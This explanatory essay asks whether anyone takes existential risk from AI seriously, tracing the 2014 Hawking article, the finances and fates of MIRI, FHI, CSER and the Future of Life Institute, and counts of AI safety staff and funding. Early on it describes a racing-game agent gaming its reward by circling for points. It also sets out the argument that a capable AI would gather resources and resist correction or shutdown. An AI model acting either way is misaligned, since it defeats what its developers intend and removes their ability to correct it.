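# Is No One Taking Existential Risk from AI Seriously? What Research Institutes and Corporate Ethics Teams Show

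## Who says that no one takes the risk seriously, and what do they mean?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An example of such a loss would be a world where people live on but can never again decide their own future. Even a terrible war or economic collapse would not count if people recovered from it.

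The usual argument for the risk begins with an ordinary engineering problem. The instructions developers give a system often differ from what they want it to do. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, describes an AI agent in a computer racing game. Its developers trained it to collect as many points as possible, assuming this would mean winning the race. Instead, the agent learned to go round in circles collecting points.

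A mistake like that is harmless in a game but could be irreversible in a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every mental task. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from correcting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and which ends up fighting humanity for resources. People might also have little time to notice the mistake, because a system good enough at AI research could improve itself faster than its developers could follow.

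Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but even a small probability can matter when the loss would be so large. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that, with more than eight billion people alive, work that lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves over eight million lives in expectation.

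AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI ethics deals with harms such as bias, unfairness, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions, mostly from systems already in use. A typical example is a lender's software that turns down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. A company's AI ethics team, sometimes called a responsible AI team, reviews or studies the company's products for such harms. A company safety team works within an AI developer on severe risks from its most advanced models.

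Some people who care about AI's present harms have considered extinction and set it aside, so concern about present harms doesn't imply concern about extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a magazine essay, describes extinction from a rogue AI as "an extremely unlikely scenario". In July 2025, the Brookings commentary recommended that researchers and policymakers give most of their time to more urgent harms, on the view that AI with general intelligence is still remote. A company can therefore employ people to work on AI ethics without anyone there worrying about extinction.

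### The 2014 article

Complaints of neglect go back to the field's founding paper, *Existential Risks*, in which Bostrom wrote that some of the gravest threats to humanity "have gone almost unrecognized", though he was referring to existential threats in general.

The best-known complaint that people neglect the risk from AI in particular came in 2014 from four scientists: the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Their article, *Stephen Hawking*, appeared in the British newspaper *The Independent* on 1 May, and its full headline ends with the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" They used the release of the film *Transcendence* to argue that superhuman AI might be the last big event in human history. They compared humanity to people who learn that a superior alien civilisation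 will arrive in a few decades and reply that the aliens should call when they get here.

The article in The Independent says that "little serious research is devoted to these issues outside non-profit institutes", and it names four of them. Two were in England, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The other two were American, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. People now cite these institutes to show that the complaint is wrong, but the article had already listed them as exceptions.

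Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues (2014) had published a slightly blunter version of nearly the same text in the *Huffington Post* by 22 April. It called the institutes "small non-profit institutes", so the authors were conceding that the institutes existed while also remarking on their size. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted that wording, including "small", in a news item on its own website.

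The article's authors had ties to the organisations it named. A University of Cambridge (2014) notice of 6 May lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board. Tegmark was also one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) puts the institute's launch event in late May, weeks after the article had named it, with Wilczek on the panel. In January 2015, The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) still described the institute as volunteer-run, and by then Hawking was on its scientific advisory board.

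The four institutes also overlapped, so they amounted to somewhat fewer than four independent efforts. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, and Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists Bostrom, who ran the Oxford institute, among the Future of Life Institute's advisers.

These ties gave the authors an interest in drawing attention to the institutes, and the biographical notes printed under the *Independent* version of the article mention university posts and prizes but none of the ties. On the other hand, advisers to these bodies were well placed to know who else was working on the problem. Anyone can also check the claim of "little serious research" without trusting the authors, because it is about quantity.

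Nine years later, Tegmark's complaint had shifted from a shortage of research to the lack of an adequate response. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) argued that people would probably launch a mission to deflect an asteroid on course for Earth, but had responded to superintelligence with "denial, mockery, and resignation". Evidence that answers one of these complaints may not answer the other.

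### Five claims in one sentence

Hardly anyone defends the literal claim that not a single person takes the risk seriously. The 2014 article comes close with its alien analogy, but it lists exceptions two sentences later. People who say "no one takes the risk seriously" are usually exaggerating a narrower claim.

A narrower claim is that almost no one outside a few institutes takes the risk seriously. The 2014 article is still the clearest statement of this claim, at least for research. More recent writers tend to single out a particular group instead. The Brookings commentary, for instance, says that "policymakers are inclined to dismiss these concerns as overblown and speculative", and concludes that they are right to focus on other things for now.

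Another complaint is that the effort is too small for the stakes, even though many people are working on the problem. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, a forum post of 20 March, Dickens (2026) compares work on alignment with the Apollo programme, whose engineers worked out minute details, ran repeated simulations and planned for remote possibilities. Dickens sees nothing like that in AI. Dickens puts investment in making AI more capable at more than 100 times investment in safety, and says the industry's plans for making superintelligence safe would not meet the standards of surgery or civil engineering. Dickens thinks that if humanity does solve the problem in time, it will be through luck.

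The post makes a series of strong claims that Dickens admitted in the comments to having "spent minimal time justifying." Its argument also depends heavily on how large one thinks the danger is. Dickens puts the chance of extinction on the current path at 25% or more, but someone who puts it at one in ten million could find the same budgets generous.

Another charge is that the people who build AI do not act on what they say. Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts on X. He wrote that people at the companies "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were nevertheless racing towards AI that improves itself. In his account, many staff at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake, while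 those at Anthropic understand it well but feel they must get there first because they think no one else will act responsibly.

Only the accusation against OpenAI is really about not taking the risk seriously. The accusation against Anthropic describes people who believe in the danger and help create it anyway, which is a different failing and arguably a worse one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, corrects some summaries by pointing out that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. He complained that it is inadequate given the pressure it operates under.

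Others draw a harsher conclusion from the same mismatch. The title of the Current Affairs essay *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* roughly sums up its argument. In *If AI Could End Humanity, Why Aren't We Acting Like It?*, Taylor (2026) blames a wider group, asking why "we" treat developing such a technology as a race.

Finally, people sometimes mean that no one has an adequate plan. Dickens also complains that every leading AI company with an alignment plan intends to have AI solve the problem, which Dickens calls "a horrifyingly bad plan". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said that the company does not yet have a plan for superintelligence. But the lack of a plan is poor evidence that no one is taking the risk seriously, just as doctors can take a disease seriously without having a cure.

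### The reply

The standard answer to all this points to institutions. Laid out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Institutes with substantial money behind them study existential risk from AI.
2. Large technology companies have AI ethics teams.
3. To found and fund such bodies is to take the risk seriously.
4. So it is false that no one takes the risk seriously.

A real example, or something close to it, appeared on an online forum in January 2026. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, 2026) made a deliberately minimal case for concern. It argued that superintelligence is a matter of time, that there is at least a 1% chance of it within five years, that no one can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that people should not neglect a credible near-term risk of that kind. The next day a commenter, fergusq, replied that no one was neglecting it. Fergusq wrote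 that the risk is "taken very seriously by major AI companies", by many other organisations and by some governments, and that "massive funds" go to AI safety research.

Fergusq makes the same inference as the argument in the list, from the existence of institutions and money to the conclusion that people take the risk seriously. But Fergusq does not mention ethics teams, and the comment is about whether more effort would be worthwhile, a question in which "neglect" has a technical meaning.

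Two details of the comment show how easily that step can go wrong. Fergusq offers as evidence that almost every university in the world researches AI, but most of that research has nothing to do with preventing extinction. A few lines later, fergusq dismisses most AI safety research as "unimportant sidetracks" with no measurable effect on the risk. The two views are compatible, but together they suggest that the world spends a lot of money on a danger and gets little protection from it, and many of those who complain would agree. Chappell did not contest the point about safety research, but pleaded ignorance and asked what others thought.

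Suppose, though, that every premise in the list is true. The conclusion then follows, but only for some of the things people mean.

| What the claim means | What would refute it | What the reply achieves if its premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| Literally no one takes the risk seriously | One person or body that does | Refutes it |
| Almost no one does outside a few institutes | Serious effort elsewhere | Refutes it for large companies, provided that ethics teams count as effort on this risk |
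| The effort is too small for the stakes | A comparison of the effort with the stakes | Shows that the effort is above zero |
| AI developers do not act on what they say | Costly decisions by those developers | Very little, since a company can fund a team and race anyway |
| No one has an adequate plan | A plan that stands up to criticism | Nothing |

The claim in the row about the few institutes already makes an exception for them, so only the ethics teams could be counterexamples. They count as counterexamples only because the third premise treats founding an ethics team as a way of taking extinction seriously. A team that spends its time checking a photo-tagging system for racial bias does valuable work, but that work is not a response to existential risk. Whether real ethics teams are like that is a factual question, and the premise assumes an answer.

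### What would count as taking it seriously

Part of the trouble is that "seriously" is vague enough for both sides to be right. One way to define it more precisely is to ask what a person or an organisation has done about the risk, and what they gave up to do it.

Saying publicly that the risk is serious is the least demanding way to take it seriously. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers thought that people found such worries hard to voice, so signing may have carried some risk to reputation. More specific warnings followed Coxon's resignation. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a co-author of an influential 2016 paper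 on AI safety, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Statements about the risk are especially hard to interpret when they come from the companies. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that sceptics have seen the companies' talk of danger as a way of making their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denies that it is a marketing stunt and says that executives and senior researchers instead tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. Both could be true of different people, and either way a company's public statements are a poor guide to how worried it is.

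Studying the risk takes time and can be uncomfortable. Gowers admits that he resisted reading about it partly because he feared it would confront him with moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation about it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent writers to warn of extinction from AI. The recording was never released, and Gowers suspects this was because he had little to offer beyond beginners' objections. He has since joined the advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute and started reading properly, because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He did this without being convinced that the danger is great, so taking the risk seriously in this sense does not require thinking it likely.

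Some people go further and pay for work on the risk. Elon Musk, one of the Future of Life Institute's advisers, gave it $10 million, and according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*, the institute divided $6.5 million among 37 researchers in its first round of grants, in 2015. A donation of that size can transform a volunteer-run institute and still be a minor expense for the donor, so the amount alone does not show how much the donor cares.

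The most demanding sign of taking the risk seriously is giving something up. In the summer of 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was abandoning mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the institute that Gowers advises. Gowers reports that Tsimerman also no longer saw much future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, so the move may not have been purely a sacrifice. Coxon gave up his job, and Stanciuc reports that he is leaving the industry altogether.

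Ordering responses by the sacrifice they require separates people who would act on their worry only when it is convenient from people who would act on it even when it hurts. For a company, that could mean releasing a model late, or never, while a competitor goes ahead. The ordering doesn't measure how much good a response does. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably achieve far more than mathematicians can, and politicians could sign one without giving up anything themselves. The institutes and teams in the standard reply show that people study the risk and that someone pays for the work. Coxon was asking about sacrifice, and a large, well-paid safety staff doesn't show that a company would make one.

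## What money and staff did the four best-known institutes have, and what became of them?

Three of the four institutes named in the 2014 article have relied on grants and donations. The exception is the Future of Life Institute, which received a windfall in 2021, and the figure often given for its endowment is the recorded value of that windfall. People who cite the institutes as evidence that someone takes existential risk from AI seriously sometimes add that the institutes have endowments. An endowment is capital that an organisation keeps and invests so that it can live on the income for decades, whereas a grant is usually spent within a few years, after which the organisation has to raise more money.

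### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of the four. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the development of AI. He then began to worry that future systems might be far more capable than people and dangerous to them, and the institute focused on that problem from 2005. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It took its present name in 2013.

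The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the only one of the four institutes that has worked almost entirely on AI. In 2014 it was still a small research group. Its review of that year, MIRI (2015), mentions two new full-time researchers, an overview of its research agenda and one research workshop. Much of its output was abstract mathematics about logic and decision-making. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a profile based on its 2014 tax return, groups it with nonprofits in the $1 million to $5 million range.

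MIRI grew, though not by much. MIRI (2025), a fundraising appeal, reports yearly spending of $5.4 million to $7.7 million from 2019 to 2024, with the peak in 2020, when the team was largest. Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists 32 employees at the end of 2022. A good part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended grants to MIRI of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years.

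Most of MIRI's other large donors are individuals. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page names twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000, and at least five of them are cryptocurrency investors or developers. MIRI's income therefore depends partly on a very volatile market, and MIRI thinks a slump in late 2025 may have reduced its donations.

MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show substantial investments but no endowment. MIRI held $9.3 million in shares at the end of the year, and investments brought in $1.8 million, more than any other source of income. But it was selling shares to cover its running costs, and its net assets fell from $19.7 million at the start of 2024 to $12.4 million at the end of 2025. American charities have to report separately any gifts they must keep permanently, and MIRI lists none. It aims to keep two years' spending in reserve, which is sensible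 for a charity but far short of an endowment.

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the institute's tax returns, gives its 2024 revenue as $1.5 million, while MIRI's audited accounts give $2.1 million. The difference almost exactly matches the rise in value of investments MIRI still held, which US tax returns don't count as revenue. By either figure, MIRI took in less than a third of the $6.5 million it spent that year.

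MIRI's finances have since improved. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, aiming for $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and a matching grant added $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz's gift was well over half of the new money. With the $10 million MIRI had expected to have at the end of 2025, the total is about $26 million, or a little over three years of its planned $8 million annual budget.

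Until about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research aimed at making it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. By early 2024, its leaders had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development. In January 2024, they announced that MIRI would now put policy and public communication first, and they called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems much better.

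The reasoning is mostly about time. Research can prevent a disaster only if it succeeds before someone builds a dangerous system, and MIRI thinks the leading companies are rushing to build one with methods nobody understands well enough. A halt would give research time to catch up. Someone who expects superintelligence to be distant, or fairly easy to control, would have no reason to make the same switch.

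According to its accounts, MIRI spent $3.2 million on research and $1.8 million on outreach in 2024, then $1.8 million on research and $3.8 million on outreach in 2025. Its advertising spending rose from $250 to $350,309 in 2025, the year Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI still supports a little technical alignment research, but it also counts most of its policy work as research, including plans for an international agreement to stop the AI race. The notes to the accounts still describe an organisation that studies "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

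This makes MIRI an awkward example for anyone who cites institutes to show that people take the risk seriously. Its staff clearly do, but after two decades of studying the problem they decided that research alone would not be enough, and they now spend more on warning others than on research.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history, that the computing entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the biggest donation in the university's history. A small portion of it paid for Nick Bostrom's new Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there, initially for three years.

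The institute had little money in its first years. In its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), one of its earliest researchers recalls that it then had three paid researchers besides Bostrom. They sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. Their first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Later the reinsurer Amlin paid £0.9 million for work on the risks of insurers all relying on the same models. Sandberg's figures imply that Martin's school at Oxford, Amlin and private donors gave about £4.2 million up to 2016, or less than £400,000 a year.

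AI gradually became the main focus of FHI's work. In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence*, which was published in 2014 and became a bestseller. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, while he was writing it.

FHI received several large grants after the book came out. Its researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty, and Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017. In 2018, FHI received a grant of up to £13.3 million. According to the Oxford Martin School (2018), it was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, with £6 million committed up front and further funds earmarked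 for recruiting staff.

At its peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. Its AI governance group, which began in 2017, eventually became its largest team. Other staff studied engineered pandemics, the ethics of future populations or why nobody has found aliens, so not all 40 worked on AI.

### Why Oxford closed it

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The AI governance group left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 FHI's headcount was back to its 2017 level. FHI's closing statement says the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, one of its researchers, learned of the closure the month before, when a university IT worker told him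 he would have to return his computer.

Former FHI staff blame bureaucracy for its closure. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by the faculty's rules and slow decisions. Staff invented a unit of administrative work, the "Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and to change topics as the world changed, but he told Ough that the faculty was used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another 40 years later. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the restrictions were designed to throttle their work.

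The university has said much less. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It also recognised the institute's "important contribution" and said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. A spokesperson told Cherwell, the student newspaper, that closing FHI had been a "difficult decision". Bostrom says the university told him it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

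Some of the best evidence for the university's side comes from former FHI staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of its offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the approved email program, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card bought for a guest, leaving the faculty with the bill. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics. Ough notes that the Global Priorities Institute, a comparable but more conventional group, had survived in the same faculty.

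Two scandals made FHI's position worse. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been planning large donations to causes like FHI's, collapsed in a fraud. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and the university suspended him while it investigated. That August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had anything to do with the closure, and the university said no. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email surfaced, which gives this some support. The email may still have made FHI harder to rescue.

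A lack of money limited FHI in its early years, but not by the end. Much of the £13.3 million grant went unspent because the faculty had too little administrative capacity to hire people and then stopped most hiring altogether. Donors also offered to pay for a larger version of a Covid forecasting project led by the researcher Jan Kulveit. The project did not expand because the university found it too difficult to accept the money, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

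Nearly all of this detail comes from FHI's side. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to be interviewed, and Ough's magazine, *Asterisk*, received funding from FHI's biggest donor. But the two accounts agree on the main point, that the trouble was administrative. Neither side says that FHI ran out of money or that Oxford had decided human extinction was not worth studying. The closure is therefore poor evidence that the university dismissed the risk. It does suggest how fragile such an institute can be, since a record grant and a bestselling book could not protect FHI from the department that housed it.

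FHI's staff discussed moving to the physics faculty, joining an Oxford college or leaving the university altogether. They were reluctant to leave because they valued the Oxford name.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded CSER, the Cambridge centre, in 2012. Its first executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from FHI.

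CSER studies many dangers besides AI. It has held workshops on nuclear security, climate change and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Its researchers have published on biodiversity loss and on deliberate changes to the climate. Rees also helped organise workshops with the Vatican, and the one in 2015 influenced the Pope's encyclical on climate change. On AI, CSER helped organise a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that produced an open letter, signed by many leading researchers, calling for research on safe and beneficial AI. In 2018 it published a report with partners in companies and think tanks on how people might misuse AI, a different problem from losing control of it.

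CSER also moved some of its AI work to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another Cambridge centre, which it launched in 2016. Price led the new centre, which studies both the opportunities and the dangers of AI. So only part of CSER's work, and probably only part of the new centre's, counts as work on existential risk from AI.

CSER is still open and has relied on grants and gifts. Its money passes through Cambridge's accounts, so it has no audited accounts of its own to compare with MIRI's.

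### The Future of Life Institute and the $665.8 million

Max Tegmark and Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014 with Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. It works mainly on advanced AI, but also on nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change. In its early years it contributed to research mostly by giving grants to other researchers, using donations such as Elon Musk's $10 million.

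The Future of Life Institute's fortune came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency named after a breed of dog. An anonymous programmer known as Ryoshi created it in August 2020 and gave half of all the coins to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the much more established cryptocurrency Ethereum. Ryoshi thought the currency would thrive as long as Buterin did not sell. In 2021, when the coins were suddenly worth billions of dollars on paper, Buterin started giving them away, some to a Covid relief fund in India and some to the institute.

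Such a gift is hard to value. A charity cannot count on selling an enormous number of coins at the quoted price, because a large sale, or even the prospect of one, drives the price down. Fortune (2021) reported that Shiba Inu fell by 33% after the donation to India. Two of the other joke currencies that Buterin gave away fell by 44% and 57%.

Buterin expected the institute to get between $10 million and $25 million for its coins. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), a story on a cryptocurrency exchange's news page, it got about $500 million, half the figure in the headline. Reference works list the institute's endowment as $665.8 million, which press coverage at the time described as the value of the cryptocurrency it had received. Charities normally record donated coins at their market price on the day they arrive, so a later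 sale at lower prices could explain why the institute ended up with about a quarter less. The $500 million is Buterin's recollection five years later, so it is best treated as approximate.

The $665.8 million is the amount the institute received in one year, which is different from an endowment that it keeps. Still, $500 million is easily enough to endow an institute. If the institute invested that much and spent 4% a year, it would have $20 million annually, more than twice what MIRI has ever spent in a year. None of the other three institutes has come close to having enough money to do this.

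The institute has spent some of the money. In July 2021 it announced a $25 million grant programme funded by Buterin's donation. It lists eight grants for 2025, totalling $7.08 million, or about 1.4% of $500 million. At that rate the money would last 70 years even without earning interest. But the institute has other expenses. It has offices in California, Washington, Brussels and London, and Buterin says it has turned towards political advocacy, which can cost far more than eight research grants. The list of grants is therefore a poor guide to how much is left. The $665.8 million figure is also a poor guide, because it was already too high in 2021 if Buterin's figure is right.

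### The four compared

| Institute | Around 2014 | Latest position | Source of funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | In the $1 million to $5 million range; hired two researchers | 2025: income $4.6 million, spending $7.7 million, net assets $12.4 million | Grants, donations and savings |
| Future of Humanity Institute | About £0.7 million a year | Closed in April 2024; around 40 staff at its peak | Grants and donations |
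| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Two years old; finances within Cambridge's | Still open within Cambridge | Grants and donations |
| Future of Life Institute | Run by volunteers; launched in May | 2025: eight grants totalling $7.08 million | Donations, then a 2021 gift that fetched about $500 million |

The £0.7 million for FHI is an estimate that spreads its multi-year funding evenly across the years. It includes about £400,000 a year from Martin's school, £225,000 from Amlin and £75,000 from a private donor. With an allowance for CSER, the four institutes together probably had well under $10 million in 2014. Musk's single donation in January 2015 may have exceeded what all four received in 2014. The 2014 article's phrase "little serious research" was fair.

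The effort was small, but it started earlier than many people realise. By 2014 MIRI had been working on the problem for nine years. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, and one of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

The four institutes were also less secure than their number suggests, because they had so many donors in common. If one or two of these donors had lost interest, several institutes would have suffered at once. Tallinn co-founded two of them and is among MIRI's largest donors. Open Philanthropy was FHI's most important funder and a major supporter of MIRI. Buterin gave to both MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, and FHI's first large grant for AI came from money Musk had given the Future of Life Institute.

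Their influence is harder to judge than their finances, but their ideas and people did reach the companies that now build the most advanced AI. Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI, later helped develop a training method in which people rate an AI system's answers and the system learns to give answers they prefer. Ough points out that every major language model now relies on this method. It was a success for alignment research, but it also makes the models more useful, and so easier to sell.

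The institutes have had mixed results in politics. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord, in a speech to the United Nations in 2021. The Future of Life Institute persuaded the European Union to cover general-purpose systems in its AI Act. MIRI reports that members of the US Congress have told it that its book influenced their thinking, but adds that it "remains to be seen" how far this will lead to action. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Musk signed it but predicted that the leading companies would ignore it, and none of them paused.

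## How many people and how much money now go to reducing the risk?

The three surviving institutes now account for only 18 of the roughly 1,100 people working on AI safety worldwide, according to the most widely cited count, from September 2025. Philanthropists gave around half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025 and may commit about three times as much in 2026, with more than half of it coming through a single grantmaker.

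### Counting the people

The 2025 count covers organisations found through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. The number of staff working on AI safety at each organisation was estimated after a visit to its website. The count is in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time workers count as one. It lists 620 FTE in technical work, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour or studying how they work inside, at organisations active in 2025. A second list, for policy, governance and advocacy, has 489 FTE.

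The same author had estimated 400 people for 2022, of whom 300 were technical, so the field nearly tripled in three years. Since 2010, the number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year, doubling in a little under four years. The number of policy staff has grown faster recently, roughly fivefold since 2022. Part of that increase may reflect a more thorough search the second time, but the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose from 45 to over 300 in the same period.

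Some errors in the count make the field look too big. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Cambridge centre that took on some of CSER's AI work, is listed with 25 staff, though someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work relates to the governance of the most advanced AI. If the same fraction holds for two other broad institutes on the list, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, the three should count for about 14 people instead of 55. Fixing both mistakes would lower the count by between 50 and 80 people.

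The omissions are probably larger. The count gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 technical staff, but a researcher there put the figure at about 18. The researcher also pointed out that many people, especially in universities, work on safety at places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. The technical list has only one Chinese group, at Peking University. The policy list includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind but leaves out Anthropic. It also gives MIRI five people, which is hard to believe of an institute that spent $7.7 million that year.

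The count also includes people working to prevent misuse of AI and to make models harder to trick, and some of that work would be worth doing even if extinction were impossible. So 1,100 is a better estimate of how many people work at organisations known for AI safety than of how many are trying to prevent extinction.

*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, where control means limiting the damage a system could do if alignment fails. A footnote shows that the figure comes from the same September 2025 count, so it isn't an independent estimate. The figure is also the count's total for the whole field, but alignment and control are mostly technical work, for which the count gives closer to 600.

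The charity's other estimate is more useful. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* argues that 1,100 is probably too low because it misses people at organisations without the AI safety label, and estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. This is a judgement with no published list of names behind it. Still, 80,000 Hours wants to persuade people that the field is short of workers, and a lower number would better support that argument. For scale, it notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

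Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. At the earlier growth rate, technical staff would have reached about 750 by September, but recruitment has probably sped up. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months. Since May it has made 95 grants to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. More people want to join the field than there are places for. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a training programme that admits only 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security.

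A reasonable guess for late 2026 is therefore somewhere between 1,500 and a few thousand people, depending mostly on how many academics one includes.

### Adding up the money

The bulletin is also the best recent summary of who pays for this work. It lists 13 funders, including Manifund, which runs a website where people propose projects in public and donors choose which to support. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses from public information. The last column of the table replaces the least certain 2026 figures with more cautious ones.

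| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Cautious figure for 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 130 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | 60 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 45 |
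| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 1,467 |

A few corrections bring the 2025 total down to a little over $500 million. Coefficient's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing new people into the field. That figure may leave out some of Coefficient's policy grants. About $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million went to AI. The table also leaves out $7 million in grants from the Future of Life Institute and whatever Astralis gave that year, which raise the total.

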